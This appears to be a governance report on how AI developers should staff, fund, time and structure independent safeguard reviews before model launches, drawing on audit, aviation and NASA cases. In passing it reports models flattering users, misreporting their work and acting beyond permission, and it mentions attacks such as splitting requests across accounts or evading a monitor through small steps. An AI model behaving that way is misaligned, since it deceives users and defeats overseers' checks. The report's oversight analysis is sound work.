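| | Who writes the safeguard assessment | Who reviews it | Who decides | Who appoints the reviewers | Who can reverse the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Not disclosed | "Appropriate governance function" | The same function, probably the Launch Review forum | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
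| Microsoft | Not disclosed | Executive officers for AI governance, or delegates | The same officers or delegates | Not disclosed | Not disclosed; the board has general oversight |
| Meta | Director of alignment and risk is responsible | Research or product teams, others "as needed" | Chief AI officer or the director | Not disclosed | Not disclosed; the board has general oversight |
| Amazon | Testers whose place in the company is not disclosed | Senior leadership | Senior leadership | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
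| xAI | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

None of these companies clearly promises that the people who review its safeguards will be separate from the launch team. Microsoft comes closest, with its rule on outside evaluators and its governance officers. At Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon, the same people or body appear to review the assessment and make the decision, so a board would have no separate reviewer's objection on record to ask about. The column on appointments has the least information.

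*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, an earlier comparison of twelve developers, found a similar pattern. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%. Anthropic scored 75%, while Microsoft and two smaller developers, G42 and Cohere, scored 25% for mentioning a related role. The study came out in December 2025, before Meta created the director's role in its published framework, so Meta might score higher now. On risk governance as a whole, the median company scored 20%, while a hypothetical company that copied the best commitment on every point would score 75%. Developers could therefore improve their written rules by copying existing commitments, even if the risks themselves are hard to measure.

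A company can write vague rules and still run a strict review. Google DeepMind's forum may be made up of independent people who often refuse launches, and Amazon's testers may report to someone with no stake in the model's sales. A company can also set up a board to review models and then bypass it, as happened with the Bing tests. The public learned of that lapse from a former employee, and the company's first response was wrong.

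The documents also make candid companies look worse than secretive ones. Meta's process is easy to criticise because Meta says that product teams may review the assessment and names the executive who decides. Google DeepMind could have the same arrangement without a reader knowing. Anyone comparing developers should therefore treat "not disclosed" as unknown, and not rank it above a disclosed weakness.

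## Choosing, placing and paying reviewers

A company that sets up a safeguard adequacy review must decide who appoints and removes the reviewers, whom they report to, who sets their pay and budget, whether they can hold shares, how long they serve, and whether people who built the safeguards can be among them. Most published frameworks leave these questions open. Nobody appears to have tested these choices at an AI developer, so the best evidence comes from Indian factories, American banks, aircraft certification, the space shuttle, and laboratory experiments in psychology.

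### Who appoints and removes them

Chief executives are well placed to appoint reviewers because they know which staff are capable and will probably listen to people they chose. But an executive who can end an appointment can influence the reviewer without saying anything. Members of OpenAI's SAG, for example, need reappointment every year and can work out which findings would be unwelcome.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much this kind of dependence can distort a review. Since 1996 the state had required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to try something different. They took 473 plants and moved about half of them, chosen at random,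 to a new system for two years. It had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that firm.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the cost of taking the measurements. Plants under the old system paid about 24,000 rupees on average, which was less than a proper audit cost.
- Engineers from independent colleges measured a random 20% of the readings again, in unannounced visits.
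- In the second year, the half of the auditors whose readings best matched these re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors very often reported a figure just below the legal limit. The table shows the share of readings for airborne particles that fell between 75% and 100% of the limit.

| | Auditors' reports | Independent re-checks |
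|---|---|---|
| Plant chose and paid its auditor | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, the old-style audits falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. The plants also polluted less afterwards, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest ones.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants that had not hired them. The improvement therefore did not depend on finding more honest auditors. This is a concern for any company that plans to protect its review mainly by choosing people of integrity.

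Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as a package, so they could not measure what random assignment achieved by itself. They argue that the parts depend on one another. For example, re-checks give an auditor little reason to be strict if a reputation for leniency still brings in clients.

The size of the effect probably does not carry over to AI developers. Many of the Gujarat auditors were inventing numbers, and other engineers could measure the true ones within a couple of weeks. An AI reviewer is more likely to be sincerely too optimistic about a risk that nobody can measure. The reviewer also draws a salary from one employer instead of competing for clients. This removes the temptation to win business by being lenient, but it gives the reviewer more to lose by displeasing the employer, since an employee who loses a job may lose a whole income and some shares, while an auditor who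 loses a client has others.

An AI developer could still borrow two parts of the design. If it has a dozen qualified reviewers, it could draw three by lot for each release, so that the launch team cannot ask for the most agreeable ones. A second team could rerun a random fifth of the tests in the safeguards report. If ten of the report's 200 test results are overstated, a team that reruns 40 of the tests has about a 90% chance of picking at least one of those ten.

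The safest arrangement is for a board committee to appoint and remove reviewers, with executives free to suggest names. Directors know fewer of the candidates than executives do and may accept whoever is suggested. But even a passive committee makes it harder for an executive to quietly dismiss a reviewer who has raised an objection, because the executive has to explain the dismissal to the committee.

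### Whom they report to

Boeing's certification staff are the closest well-documented parallel to in-house AI reviewers. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve each new aircraft design. It has limited staff, and manufacturers know their own products better, so for more than fifty years it has let some of their employees do part of the work on its behalf. At Boeing, these "authorized representatives" belong to an internal unit and act for the regulator when they check a design, but Boeing employs them.

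In November 2016, at the height of work to certify the 737 MAX, Boeing surveyed members of the unit about undue pressure. More than 520 took part, according to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Of those who responded, 39% believed they had experienced undue pressure, four-fifths of them more than once. They mentioned heavy workloads, tight schedules and confusion over their "dual role" as the regulator's representative and Boeing's expert.

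Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told Congress that 97% of employees surveyed understood the process for reporting undue pressure. But DeFazio and Larsen, the two Democrats who led the House investigation, wrote in a letter that 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it.

The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017. Two crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The House Transportation Committee's Democratic staff, who wrote the report, concluded that the representatives could not act independently of Boeing on the MAX. The staff also found several cases of representatives not telling the FAA important safety information because no rule required them to. Some of these representatives had raised the problem inside Boeing.

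The survey recorded perceptions and does not show that pressure changed any particular decision. The investigators also blamed the crashes on technical flaws, wrong assumptions about how pilots would react, and poor oversight by the FAA. But a survey that a company runs on its own staff may well understate the problem. The FAA was still pursuing the question years later, sending Boeing letters of investigation about potential undue pressure on unit members in June 2019 and March 2020, as Claims Journal (2020) reported.

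The FAA had already tried a narrow remedy after finding that unit members were representing Boeing's interests instead of the regulator's. In a settlement that took effect in January 2016, Boeing agreed that the people in the unit's top two posts "will not advocate" for the company. Ten months later, the survey still found widespread pressure. The rule limited what those two people could argue for, but the representatives continued to work for managers who wanted the aircraft certified.

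An AI developer should require reviewers to send serious objections to the board committee. If reviewers are merely allowed to do so, each has to decide whether an objection is worth annoying an executive. If every unresolved objection goes to the committee automatically, sending one is no longer disloyal.

The committee should also be required to reply to the concerns it receives. Ed Pierson, a former senior manager at Boeing's 737 factory, wrote to every Boeing director in February 2019 about production problems there. He never received an answer, and the second 737 MAX crash happened less than three weeks after he wrote. Investigators found no evidence that the problems he described contributed to either crash, so his case shows only that a board can leave such a letter unanswered.

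Reporting only to the board also has drawbacks, because directors are not around every day and a reviewer outside the management chain may hear about design changes late. A sensible compromise is to have an executive outside research and product supervise the reviewer day to day, while the board committee controls appointments, pay and dismissal.

Evidence from banks suggests that a risk team's standing is related to later problems. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) scored large American banking groups on the strength and independence of their risk management. Groups with higher scores before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans, less tail risk (exposure to extreme losses) and better returns during it. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score was followed by lower tail risk.

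These banks weren't assigned risk managers at random, so a cautious board may have both appointed a strong risk officer and avoided dangerous loans, in which case the officer deserves less of the credit. In an earlier version, based on the 74 largest listed groups, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) accounted for size, profitability, corporate governance, how closely the chief executive's pay followed performance, and lasting differences between the banks. These controls rule out many other explanations, but not the possibility that a board became more cautious over time. The score also combines several features, so a company can't use it to work out how much the reporting line matters by itself.

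The bank study is closer to AI developers than the Gujarat experiment in one respect, because it concerns risk managers inside for-profit companies. But a strong risk officer at a bank protects the shareholders, while an AI reviewer may have to oppose shareholders' interests. The study therefore gives reason to think standing helps reviewers, but less reason to think an AI developer would grant it willingly.

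Placement may also matter among colleagues at the same employer. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Griffin and Tang, which found that a credit rating agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the more business-oriented team that rated them. The size of the gap between the two teams' assessments predicted later downgrades. The teams had different jobs, so their position may not explain all of the difference in accuracy.

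Employing reviewers outside the company does not fully protect their independence. The House Transportation Committee found that senior managers at the FAA, a government agency, had sometimes overruled their own technical experts in support of Boeing's business interests, once over a rudder cable on the MAX and once over lightning protection on the 787. JPMorgan's validators, who did not report to the traders, also gave way to pressure.

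### Who sets their budget and pay

NASA repeatedly created safety offices without giving them independent funding. It set up separate offices in 1967, after a fire killed three astronauts during a ground test, but tied their funding to the programmes they were supposed to oversee, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). After the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, a commission told NASA to create a safety office independent of its programmes. NASA created one at headquarters, but its head lacked direct authority, and safety work across the agency still depended on the programmes and field centres for funding.

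In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, warned that the safety offices at NASA's field centres got most of their money from the activities they oversaw. It recommended central funding, which NASA did not adopt. In 2002 an outside task force suggested giving an independent safety body one of three "keys" to each launch, so that it could stop any flight. In February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth, killing all seven astronauts, after a piece of foam had hit its wing during launch.

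The Columbia Accident Investigation Board put as much weight on NASA's culture and organisation as on the foam strike. It found that shuttle safety staff had often accepted critical risks without adequate analysis and had stayed silent when they should have objected. Board member Stephen Turcotte, quoted by Warwick, explained the board's main organisational remedy by saying that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins".

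That remedy was an independent technical authority, which NASA headquarters would fund directly, according to the text published by Spaceflight Now. Only the authority could grant exceptions to technical standards. It would also decide which events counted as anomalies and check for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. The power to define an anomaly would be valuable at an AI developer, where somebody has to decide whether a successful attack on a filter means that the filter failed or that the test was unrealistic.

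NASA acted on much of this. Its return-to-flight plan describes a new engineering and safety centre that would provide independent testing and review (NASA 2004). It also established an independent technical authority. SpaceRef reported that the task group assessing NASA's preparations said the agency had met the intent of the board's management recommendations. This is evidence that a large organisation can build such a body, but not that the body would resist pressure to meet a launch schedule several years later. The accident board doubted that the new vigilance would last, and asked for annual reports to Congress.

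The case for separate funding rests on one agency's history, and there is no similar agency with centrally funded safety offices to compare it with. The board also blamed schedule pressure, budget cuts and a habit of treating past success as proof of safety. Still, it is easy to see how funding could affect a review, since a manager who pays for a test can reduce its scope without forbidding it.

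Much of the budget for reviews at an AI developer is computing power. Reviewers who want to attack a filter for two weeks need access to the model and machines to run it on, and both are in short supply just before a launch. If reviewers have to borrow machines from the launch team, it can truthfully say that none are free. Meta's framework, for example, makes the chief AI officer responsible for the review director's computing power.

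The board could instead reserve computing power and money for reviewers each year, and require its own approval for any cut. Some machines would sit idle between releases, and the board would sometimes reserve too much or too little. Lending idle machines to researchers would reduce the waste, provided the reviewers could take them back without permission.

It is also hard to decide what a company should reward when it pays reviewers. In Gujarat, reported pollution rose sharply at the start of the second year, just when payment for accuracy began. Duflo and colleagues take this as evidence that the payment had a separate effect, though they did not vary it experimentally. They also cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires in which higher wages reduced corruption only when an audit was reasonably likely. Paying reviewers well may therefore achieve little unless someone also checks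 their work.

An AI developer can't pay for accuracy in the same way, because it will rarely learn whether a judgement about catastrophe was right. A bonus for launches would be worse than no bonus, and a bonus for objections would encourage reviewers to invent them. A fixed salary set by people outside the launch team is safer. The company could add a reward for accurate predictions about test attacks, which it can check, but the reward would have to be small, or reviewers would spend their time on whatever was easiest to predict.

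### Whether they hold shares

AI developers often pay staff partly in shares, which gives reviewers a financial interest in the company's success. The argument for this is that shareholders also lose money if a release goes badly, but the expected loss can be smaller than the gain from launching. For example, if a reviewer holds $2 million in shares and a launch would raise the share price by 2%, the reviewer would gain $40,000. A disaster that halved the price would cost the reviewer $1 million, but if the chance of that is 1%, the expected loss is only $10,000.

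On these invented figures, the reviewer stands to profit from the release if the chance of disaster is below 4%. In the example at the start, the release was worthwhile for people overall only if that chance was below 0.2%. Owning shares gives the reviewer a reason to protect the company, and in both examples the company's interest favours taking too much risk.

Experiments give reason to doubt that reviewers can put such a sum out of their minds, even if many would say they can. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, compared the public statements and private judgements of people affiliated with somebody who had a stake in the answer. The affiliation influenced both, even when participants had clear incentives to be objective. Because the public and private judgements agreed, the researchers concluded that people believed their own biased assessments.

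Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) call this process "moral seduction" in an earlier paper on American auditors, *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*. They argue that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. One possible reason is that self-interest affects judgement automatically, while professional duty takes deliberate effort to apply.

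These experiments seem to conflict with the results from Gujarat, where better incentives made auditors far more truthful. Duflo and colleagues saw their study partly as a test of the claim that auditors with close ties to clients cannot be impartial. The most likely explanation is that the Gujarat study dealt with deliberate falsification and the laboratory experiments with sincere misjudgment. An auditor who makes up a reading knows it is false and can stop when the incentives change, but someone who sincerely misjudges the evidence doesn't know there is anything to correct. Random assignment in Gujarat also removed much of the auditors' tie to the client, whereas the laboratory participants kept theirs.

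Reviewers at AI developers probably resemble the laboratory participants more closely. Their ties are also stronger, since they have spent years at the company and may have much of their wealth in it. But their professional training, and colleagues who can criticise their reasoning, could correct some of the bias. The bias therefore seems likely to run in the same direction in a real safeguard review, but its size there cannot be estimated from a laboratory result.

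The simplest remedy is to pay reviewers in cash instead of new shares and have them sell any shares they already own on dates that someone else sets in advance. Selling may be difficult at a private company, which could instead buy the shares back or keep large shareholders off the review.

This would make recruitment harder, because an engineer who expects the shares to triple will want a lot of cash to give them up. If ten reviewers each needed an extra $1 million a year, the total cost would be $10 million, far less than the $200 million that one release earned in the earlier example. The offer might even help to select the right people, since a review needs a few people who are less convinced that the company will succeed, and those willing to swap the shares for cash probably are.

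Selling the shares would not remove all of a reviewer's bias. Moore and colleagues found that affiliation with an interested party can bias judgment, and a reviewer paid in cash still works for the company and socializes with the launch team. Founders are a harder case because they may be unwilling to sell, and their reputations depend on the product whether or not they own shares.

### How long they serve

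A reviewer with a long, fixed term can displease an executive without losing their job. They also have time to learn how the safeguards work, and they can remember what the launch team promised the year before. But after several years of working with the same people, a reviewer may have defended their own earlier decisions so often that raising a new objection feels like admitting a mistake.

Rotation is the usual remedy for excessive familiarity, but Gujarat's experience suggests that it shouldn't be relied on. The old system there already limited an audit firm to three consecutive years at a plant. Auditors still had a financial incentive to be lenient, because the plant chose its next auditor and other plants were looking for one too. In the United States, three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator, supported mandatory rotation of company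 auditors in 2002, but Congress did not adopt it.

A single term of three or four years, with no reappointment, would give an AI reviewer reasonable protection. The company should stagger the terms so that experienced reviewers do not all leave at once. It should also settle early where each reviewer will go next. If a reviewer expects to return to the research division, its head is a future boss, and objecting in the final year could damage the reviewer's career. The board committee could guarantee a post at the same level, preferably in a group whose work the reviewer has not judged.

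AI changes quickly enough that a reviewer's technical knowledge could be out of date well before a three-year term ends. Shorter terms keep knowledge current, but reviewers then need their next job sooner. If a company needs recent expertise, it can bring in engineers for a single review and leave the final judgement to people with longer terms.

### Whether they helped to build the safeguards

The engineers who built a filter know things that no report contains, such as which attack they never managed to block or which test they ran only once. Excluding them entirely from the review would waste this knowledge, but letting them judge the filter would be worse because it would bring back self-review, a problem Anthropic's RSO also faces.

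The people who built a safeguard should answer reviewers' questions and hand over their notes, but have no say in the conclusion. Someone who moves from building safeguards to reviewing them should wait before judging their own work. A year might be enough if the company has replaced most of the system by then, but an engineer who designed the whole approach may need to wait longer.

### The case against separation

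Critics of separation argue that distance makes reviewers worse at their job, and NASA's history supports them. In 1996 NASA handed much of its shuttle work to a single contractor and planned to keep "insight" into safety through reviews and performance measures. Experienced engineers moved to other jobs, and less experienced ones took over the monitoring. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that the change had eroded NASA's technical expertise and left it dependent on the contractor to find problems. A reviewer who sees an AI model only through a launch team's summary could become similarly dependent on that team.

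Distance also makes it harder for reviewers to be heard, so an independent team can reach a worrying conclusion and still have no practical way to change the decision. During Columbia's last flight, a team of engineers studied the damage the foam might have done. According to the board, the team had good leadership and the right expertise, but its task was unclear and it had little direct connection to the managers running the mission. The board considered this weak connection the most compelling reason for the poor communication about the debris.

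Separate reviewers may also learn of problems too late. If they first see a filter a week before launch, they can ask for small repairs but hardly for a different design. Mark Chen's argument for merging safety with research at OpenAI is strongest on this point.

The most troubling possibility is that engineers become less careful because someone else will check their work. Suppose engineers working alone catch 90% of serious flaws. Reviewers who catch half of the remaining 10% would cut the share that gets through to 5%. But if the engineers relax and catch only 80%, and the reviewers catch half of the remaining 20%, then 10% get through, the same share as before the company paid for a review.

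These arguments are strong against keeping reviewers in another building and showing them a finished report, but much weaker against appointing and paying them separately. A reviewer can sit with the engineers every day, read their test logs and still have a salary that the engineers don't control. Boeing's representatives knew the aircraft well, and their main problem was a lack of protection from the people who needed their approval.

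However, a reviewer who works with the builders all year may come to share their hopes. Pairing two reviewers would reduce this risk. One would follow the safeguards from the first design and understand why the builders made each choice. The other would read the safeguards report without having worked on the project. Each would write down a conclusion before they discussed it, because otherwise the newcomer would probably defer to the colleague who knew more. The decision-makers would see both conclusions.

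If each review pairs an expert with a newcomer, the expert can be an engineer who rotates into the review team for a couple of years and reviews systems they did not build. A separate budget helps the newcomer because reviewers with their own machines and testers can try an attack themselves when they doubt the builders' explanation, so they need less inside knowledge to check it.

None of these measures keeps the builders careful, so the head of the team that built the safeguards should sign the safeguards report and remain responsible for its accuracy, whatever the reviewers conclude. The company could also look into why the builders missed each serious flaw that reviewers found. It would need to avoid punishing ordinary mistakes, since engineers who expect punishment will be slower to show reviewers results that look bad. Engineers should face much worse consequences for concealing a failed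 test than for the failure itself.

A developer with fifty employees cannot afford pairs of reviewers or idle machines. It can still take decisions about a reviewer's pay and job away from whoever runs the launch, with almost no loss of expertise. If the founder runs the launch and also controls the board, that step will do little, and the company will have to look for independent review outside the company.

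## Running the review before a launch date

Even well-chosen reviewers will do a poor job if they get the model only a few days before the launch. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. That July, The Washington Post reported that the company's leaders had set the launch date and that staff had fitted their tests for catastrophic risk into a single week. Three people familiar with the launch told the newspaper that the safety team had felt pressure to hurry, and one of them complained that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe.

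A member of the Preparedness team told the Post that a week was enough to complete the tests, but admitted that the timing was squeezed and that the team was rethinking its approach. OpenAI denied cutting corners. Anyone who had found a serious problem that week would have had to ask the company to cancel a launch it was already preparing to celebrate. The case is not evidence that hurried testers passed a dangerous model, because OpenAI later published an overall risk rating of "medium" for the model, and its rules at the time allowed it to release models with that rating.

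Reviewers may have even less time now. In a July 2026 memo quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), Mark Chen told OpenAI staff that release cycles "have come down greatly". David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, later resigned and wrote in The Atlantic that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

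People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace* reports that Robinson blames culture more than missing rules and wants AI developers to plan as slowly and carefully as nuclear plant operators do. He may be right that no procedure can make a hurried company careful, but a good one can at least show that the company is rushing.

### Working back from the launch

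The review needs five steps, in this order:

1. The company fixes the standard for the safeguards before anyone sees the results.
2. The launch team hands over the final model and the raw test data.
3. The reviewers run their own attacks on the safeguards.
4. The reviewers write down their finding before they discuss it with the launch team.
5. The decision-makers read the finding and decide.

Suppose testing takes 10 working days and writing takes 5. If the final model arrives less than 15 working days before the launch, the reviewers have to rush or judge an earlier version. Even 15 days leaves no time to act on the finding before the launch. If executives need 3 days to decide, engineers need 4 to repair a flaw and reviewers need 3 to test the repair, the launch team has to deliver the model 25 working days before the launch.

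| Final model arrives | Testing | Writing | Left for decision and repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 working days before launch | 10 days | 5 days | 10 days |
| 15 working days before launch | 10 days | 5 days | None |
| 8 working days before launch | 3 days | 5 days | None |

Cutting the tests from ten days to three weakens the review more than its written finding may show. Suppose the reviewers try 30 attacks a day on a filter that lets 1% of attacks through. They have a 95% chance of seeing at least one attack succeed in ten days (300 attempts), but only a 60% chance in three days (90 attempts). If no attack succeeds, they can be 95% confident after 300 attempts that the filter lets through fewer than one attack in 100, but after 90 attempts only that it lets through fewer than about one in 30. In both cases they could truthfully write that they found no way past the filter. These figures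 assume that the attempts are independent and resemble what real attackers would try, so the true uncertainty is larger.

A five-week review could have filled most of the gap between OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. There were 18 full working days between OpenAI's first public warning and the launch of GPT-6 Astra, which would cover the testing and writing in this example but not the repairs. OpenAI does not appear to have published when its reviewers received the final version.

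A developer can save time by letting reviewers practise on earlier versions. The reviewers can learn where the safeguards are weak, prepare their attacks, and then rerun any test that a later change could have affected on the final version. They should decide which old results still hold, since the launch team has an obvious reason to say that all of them do. The company can check that customers get what the reviewers tested by recording a hash of the model and its filters in the finding. A hash is a short code computed from the files, and it changes if anyone alters them. If the hash at launch differs from the one in the finding, the reviewers tested a different version.

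If the model reaches the reviewers four days late, the company should also postpone the launch by four days. Otherwise every engineering delay shortens the review, because the review is the last step before a launch date that everyone else treats as fixed. The marketing staff will dislike a movable date, but they could announce a launch month instead of an exact day.

### Fixing the standard

Developers already set some conditions in advance. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared early policies and found that they state when a company should halt deployment because its safeguards are insufficient, and when it should run its tests. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, an early commentary on OpenAI's policy, approves of making decisions depend on results "in a prespecified way". But conditions such as "sufficiently minimize" are too general to bind anyone in a particular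 review.

For each route to harm, the company should write down the test, the pass mark and the consequence of failing. For example, the model might pass if five expert testers, with 40 hours each, get complete answers to at most one of 20 dangerous questions. If they get more, the company will release the model only to customers it has vetted.

A developer can easily change the pass mark once results come in. Suppose the testers get four complete answers from the model, and somebody on the launch team argues that three of them would not really have helped an attacker. The argument may be correct, but nobody would have examined the answers so closely if the model had passed. The last change to the standard should predate the first test result, which an auditor can check by comparing the dates. Reviewers should be free to tighten the standard later, but loosening it should require a written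 reason and the board committee's agreement.

No standard covers every failure. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reported that when some staff began using a model trained for long tasks, they saw new kinds of failure that the company's pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of the model's whole sequence of actions, and then restored limited access.

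OpenAI took this as support for iterative deployment, which means releasing systems in stages and strengthening the safeguards as problems appear. Robinson thinks the company relies on it too much. The episode is good evidence for a period of limited use by staff before the review, since ten days of testing may miss a fault that develops over a long task. It is weaker evidence for finding such faults after customers have the model. The standard should therefore include a trial inside the company and let reviewers object on grounds that nobody listed beforehand.

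### Evidence the launch team did not choose

The reviewers need the model exactly as customers will get it, with the final filters, instructions and access rules. They also need every test log, including those from tests that failed or were stopped early. A company has little excuse for giving its own reviewers less access than OpenAI's November 2026 agreements give outside assessors. According to thezvi, those assessors can receive model checkpoints (saved versions from different stages of training), source code, training and evaluation data, and access to the engineers, depending on the evaluation.

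A summary can mislead even if every figure in it is true. Suppose a weak filter has a 20% chance of passing a test by luck. If engineers run the test five times and report only the best result, the filter has a 67% chance of appearing to pass. The simplest protection is to number every run automatically. If the numbers go up to 60 and the reviewers have 52 logs, they should ask for the other eight before reading further.

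Once the reviewers have the evidence, they should run their own attacks on the safeguards, because repeating the builders' tests mostly confirms that the builders calculated their results correctly. Reviewers could try languages that the builders left out, split a dangerous request across several accounts, or give an agent a long task and see whether it stays within its instructions. They should keep some of these attacks secret until they have finished, or engineers may block those particular attacks without fixing the underlying weakness.

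At some companies this step will become just a second reading of the safeguards report. An outsider can check for this by comparing the report with the reviewers' finding. If every attack in the finding also appears in the report, the reviewers probably ran none of their own. Another bad sign is a finding that describes only successful defences and omits how much time or computing power the reviewers had.

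### Writing before talking

Reviewers will need to ask the builders factual questions throughout the tests, but they should not discuss their conclusions until they have written them down. If two reviewers work together, the company should save both written conclusions with the date. The launch team can then correct mistakes in a separate reply.

Without this rule, reviewers tend to negotiate. A reviewer mentions over lunch that the filter looks inadequate, a colleague explains how hard everyone has worked on it, and the written finding says that the filter has "room for improvement". The evidence has not changed, but the executives never learn that a reviewer thought the filter was inadequate. A verdict that softened between the first draft and the last, with no new test to explain it, suggests that this has happened, but nobody can check for it if the company can produce only one draft.

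OpenAI's guidelines for training runs, thezvi notes, provide for dissents in the form of pre-mortems, in which people imagine that a project has already failed and explain why. This is useful because people find it easier to write "the monitor missed it because the agent split the task into small steps" when a colleague has asked for reasons than to volunteer the same worry in a room full of people who want to launch.

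Reviewers also have to believe that they will not lose their jobs over a critical finding. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information, and denied that it had dismissed them for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The researchers warned that the dismissals could discourage others from speaking openly about risks.

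Outsiders cannot settle that dispute, but a reviewer watching it might reasonably wonder which facts are safe to write down. A company can remove most of the doubt by naming the people who may receive a finding and promising in writing that a reviewer who sends them relevant information, however sensitive, has not broken any rule.

### A doubt without a number

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The model could reinforce a user's anger or encourage an impulsive plan. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and explained its mistake in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

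OpenAI's standard tests had looked good, and so had a trial with a small share of users, but some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, so it had to choose between favourable results and a few people's impressions. It relied on the results, and later called that the wrong decision.

This is a rare first-hand account of a company releasing a model despite its testers' doubts, although the check covered everyday behaviour rather than safeguards against catastrophe. The user trial was less reassuring than it looked, because people often like flattery and the model's flattery may have improved its ratings. A launch team could make a similar mistake if it treated a fall in complaints about a misuse filter as proof that the filter worked.

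OpenAI promised afterwards to block launches based on qualitative signals even when the figures look good. For this to work, reviewers need a way to turn an impression into something executives can act on. A reviewer who thinks a model is "off" should write down what the model would do if the suspicion were right, and propose a short test. In this case, somebody could have written 200 messages in which a user proposes a bad idea, and counted how often the new and old versions each agreed with the user. That might have taken two days. If the company will not wait that long, the reviewer should still include the doubt in the finding and note that nobody tested it.

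### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had both favourable and unfavourable results in September 2026, and did not launch. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The company had planned to release the model within days or weeks, and its annual developer conference was on 29 September, according to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης λόγω ανησυχιών*, which cites The Wall Street Journal.

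Saachi Jain, the head of safety, told the Journal that the model had done worse than GPT-6 Astra in two areas. It was less honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also continued with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools even when that might be unsafe. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Jain as saying that anything to do with safety and alignment involves a trade-off.

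The model had improved in other ways. It could complete more demanding work without help, wrote better, and was less prone to what OpenAI calls laziness, or giving up when a task gets difficult. Jain described the aim as a balance between keeping a model within its limits and stopping it from being lazy. On this account, OpenAI did not let the gains make up for the losses. That is a good reason to set a separate pass mark for each risk, because in a combined score the extra diligence could have hidden the dishonesty.

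Reporters credit the decision to "the company" and do not say whether Jain recommended it or Sam Altman made it personally. An executive probably made it based on evidence from safety staff, since OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision on releases.

The case is encouraging because major developers rarely shelve a finished model on safety grounds, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. But it did not test the review severely, because safety and commercial interest mostly favored the same decision. A model that misreports its work is also a bad product, and Altman said on CNBC that the decision was in the normal course of business because the model would not have been good for users. OpenAI also already had GPT-6 Astra to sell and hoped to train later models from the same base. The harder case is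 a model that customers would love but that has weak safeguards against a few of them.

### After a negative finding

A finding that the safeguards are inadequate should go to the executives and the board committee at the same time. Otherwise the executives can negotiate with the reviewers before any director knows of a disagreement.

Some developers involve senior bodies when a test gives a certain result, rather than when a reviewer objects. Google DeepMind's 2025 policy, as quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans*, required corporate governance bodies to approve the response plan once a model reached an alert threshold. This rule works even if reviewers are too timid to object. It does not help if the dispute is about whether the test was hard enough, because a model that passes an easy test never reaches the threshold. A company should therefore notify the board both when a model reaches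 a threshold and when a reviewer objects.

The executives can respond by fixing the problem, narrowing the release or cancelling it. If they want to launch anyway, the chief executive should have to write the reasons personally before the launch. In that document, the chief executive should answer each objection, distinguish new evidence from a new interpretation of old evidence, and state what would make the company withdraw the model. The board committee should then have at least five working days to read it. With three days for the decision, this fits into the 10 days the timetable leaves after the finding.

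This rule can become a formality. The clearest sign is a memo that describes the benefits of launching at length but never mentions the attack that got past the safeguards. A memo dated after the launch is worse, because its author was defending a decision already made.

The reviewers might also say nothing, perhaps because they ran out of time or could not agree. Silence should never count as approval. If it did, the launch team would gain from delivering the model late, since the model would be approved if the reviewers ran out of time.

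During training, OpenAI's monitoring system sends likely violations of critical security boundaries to staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The rule for pausing a launch should be at least as strict, since a launch can usually wait much longer than 30 minutes.

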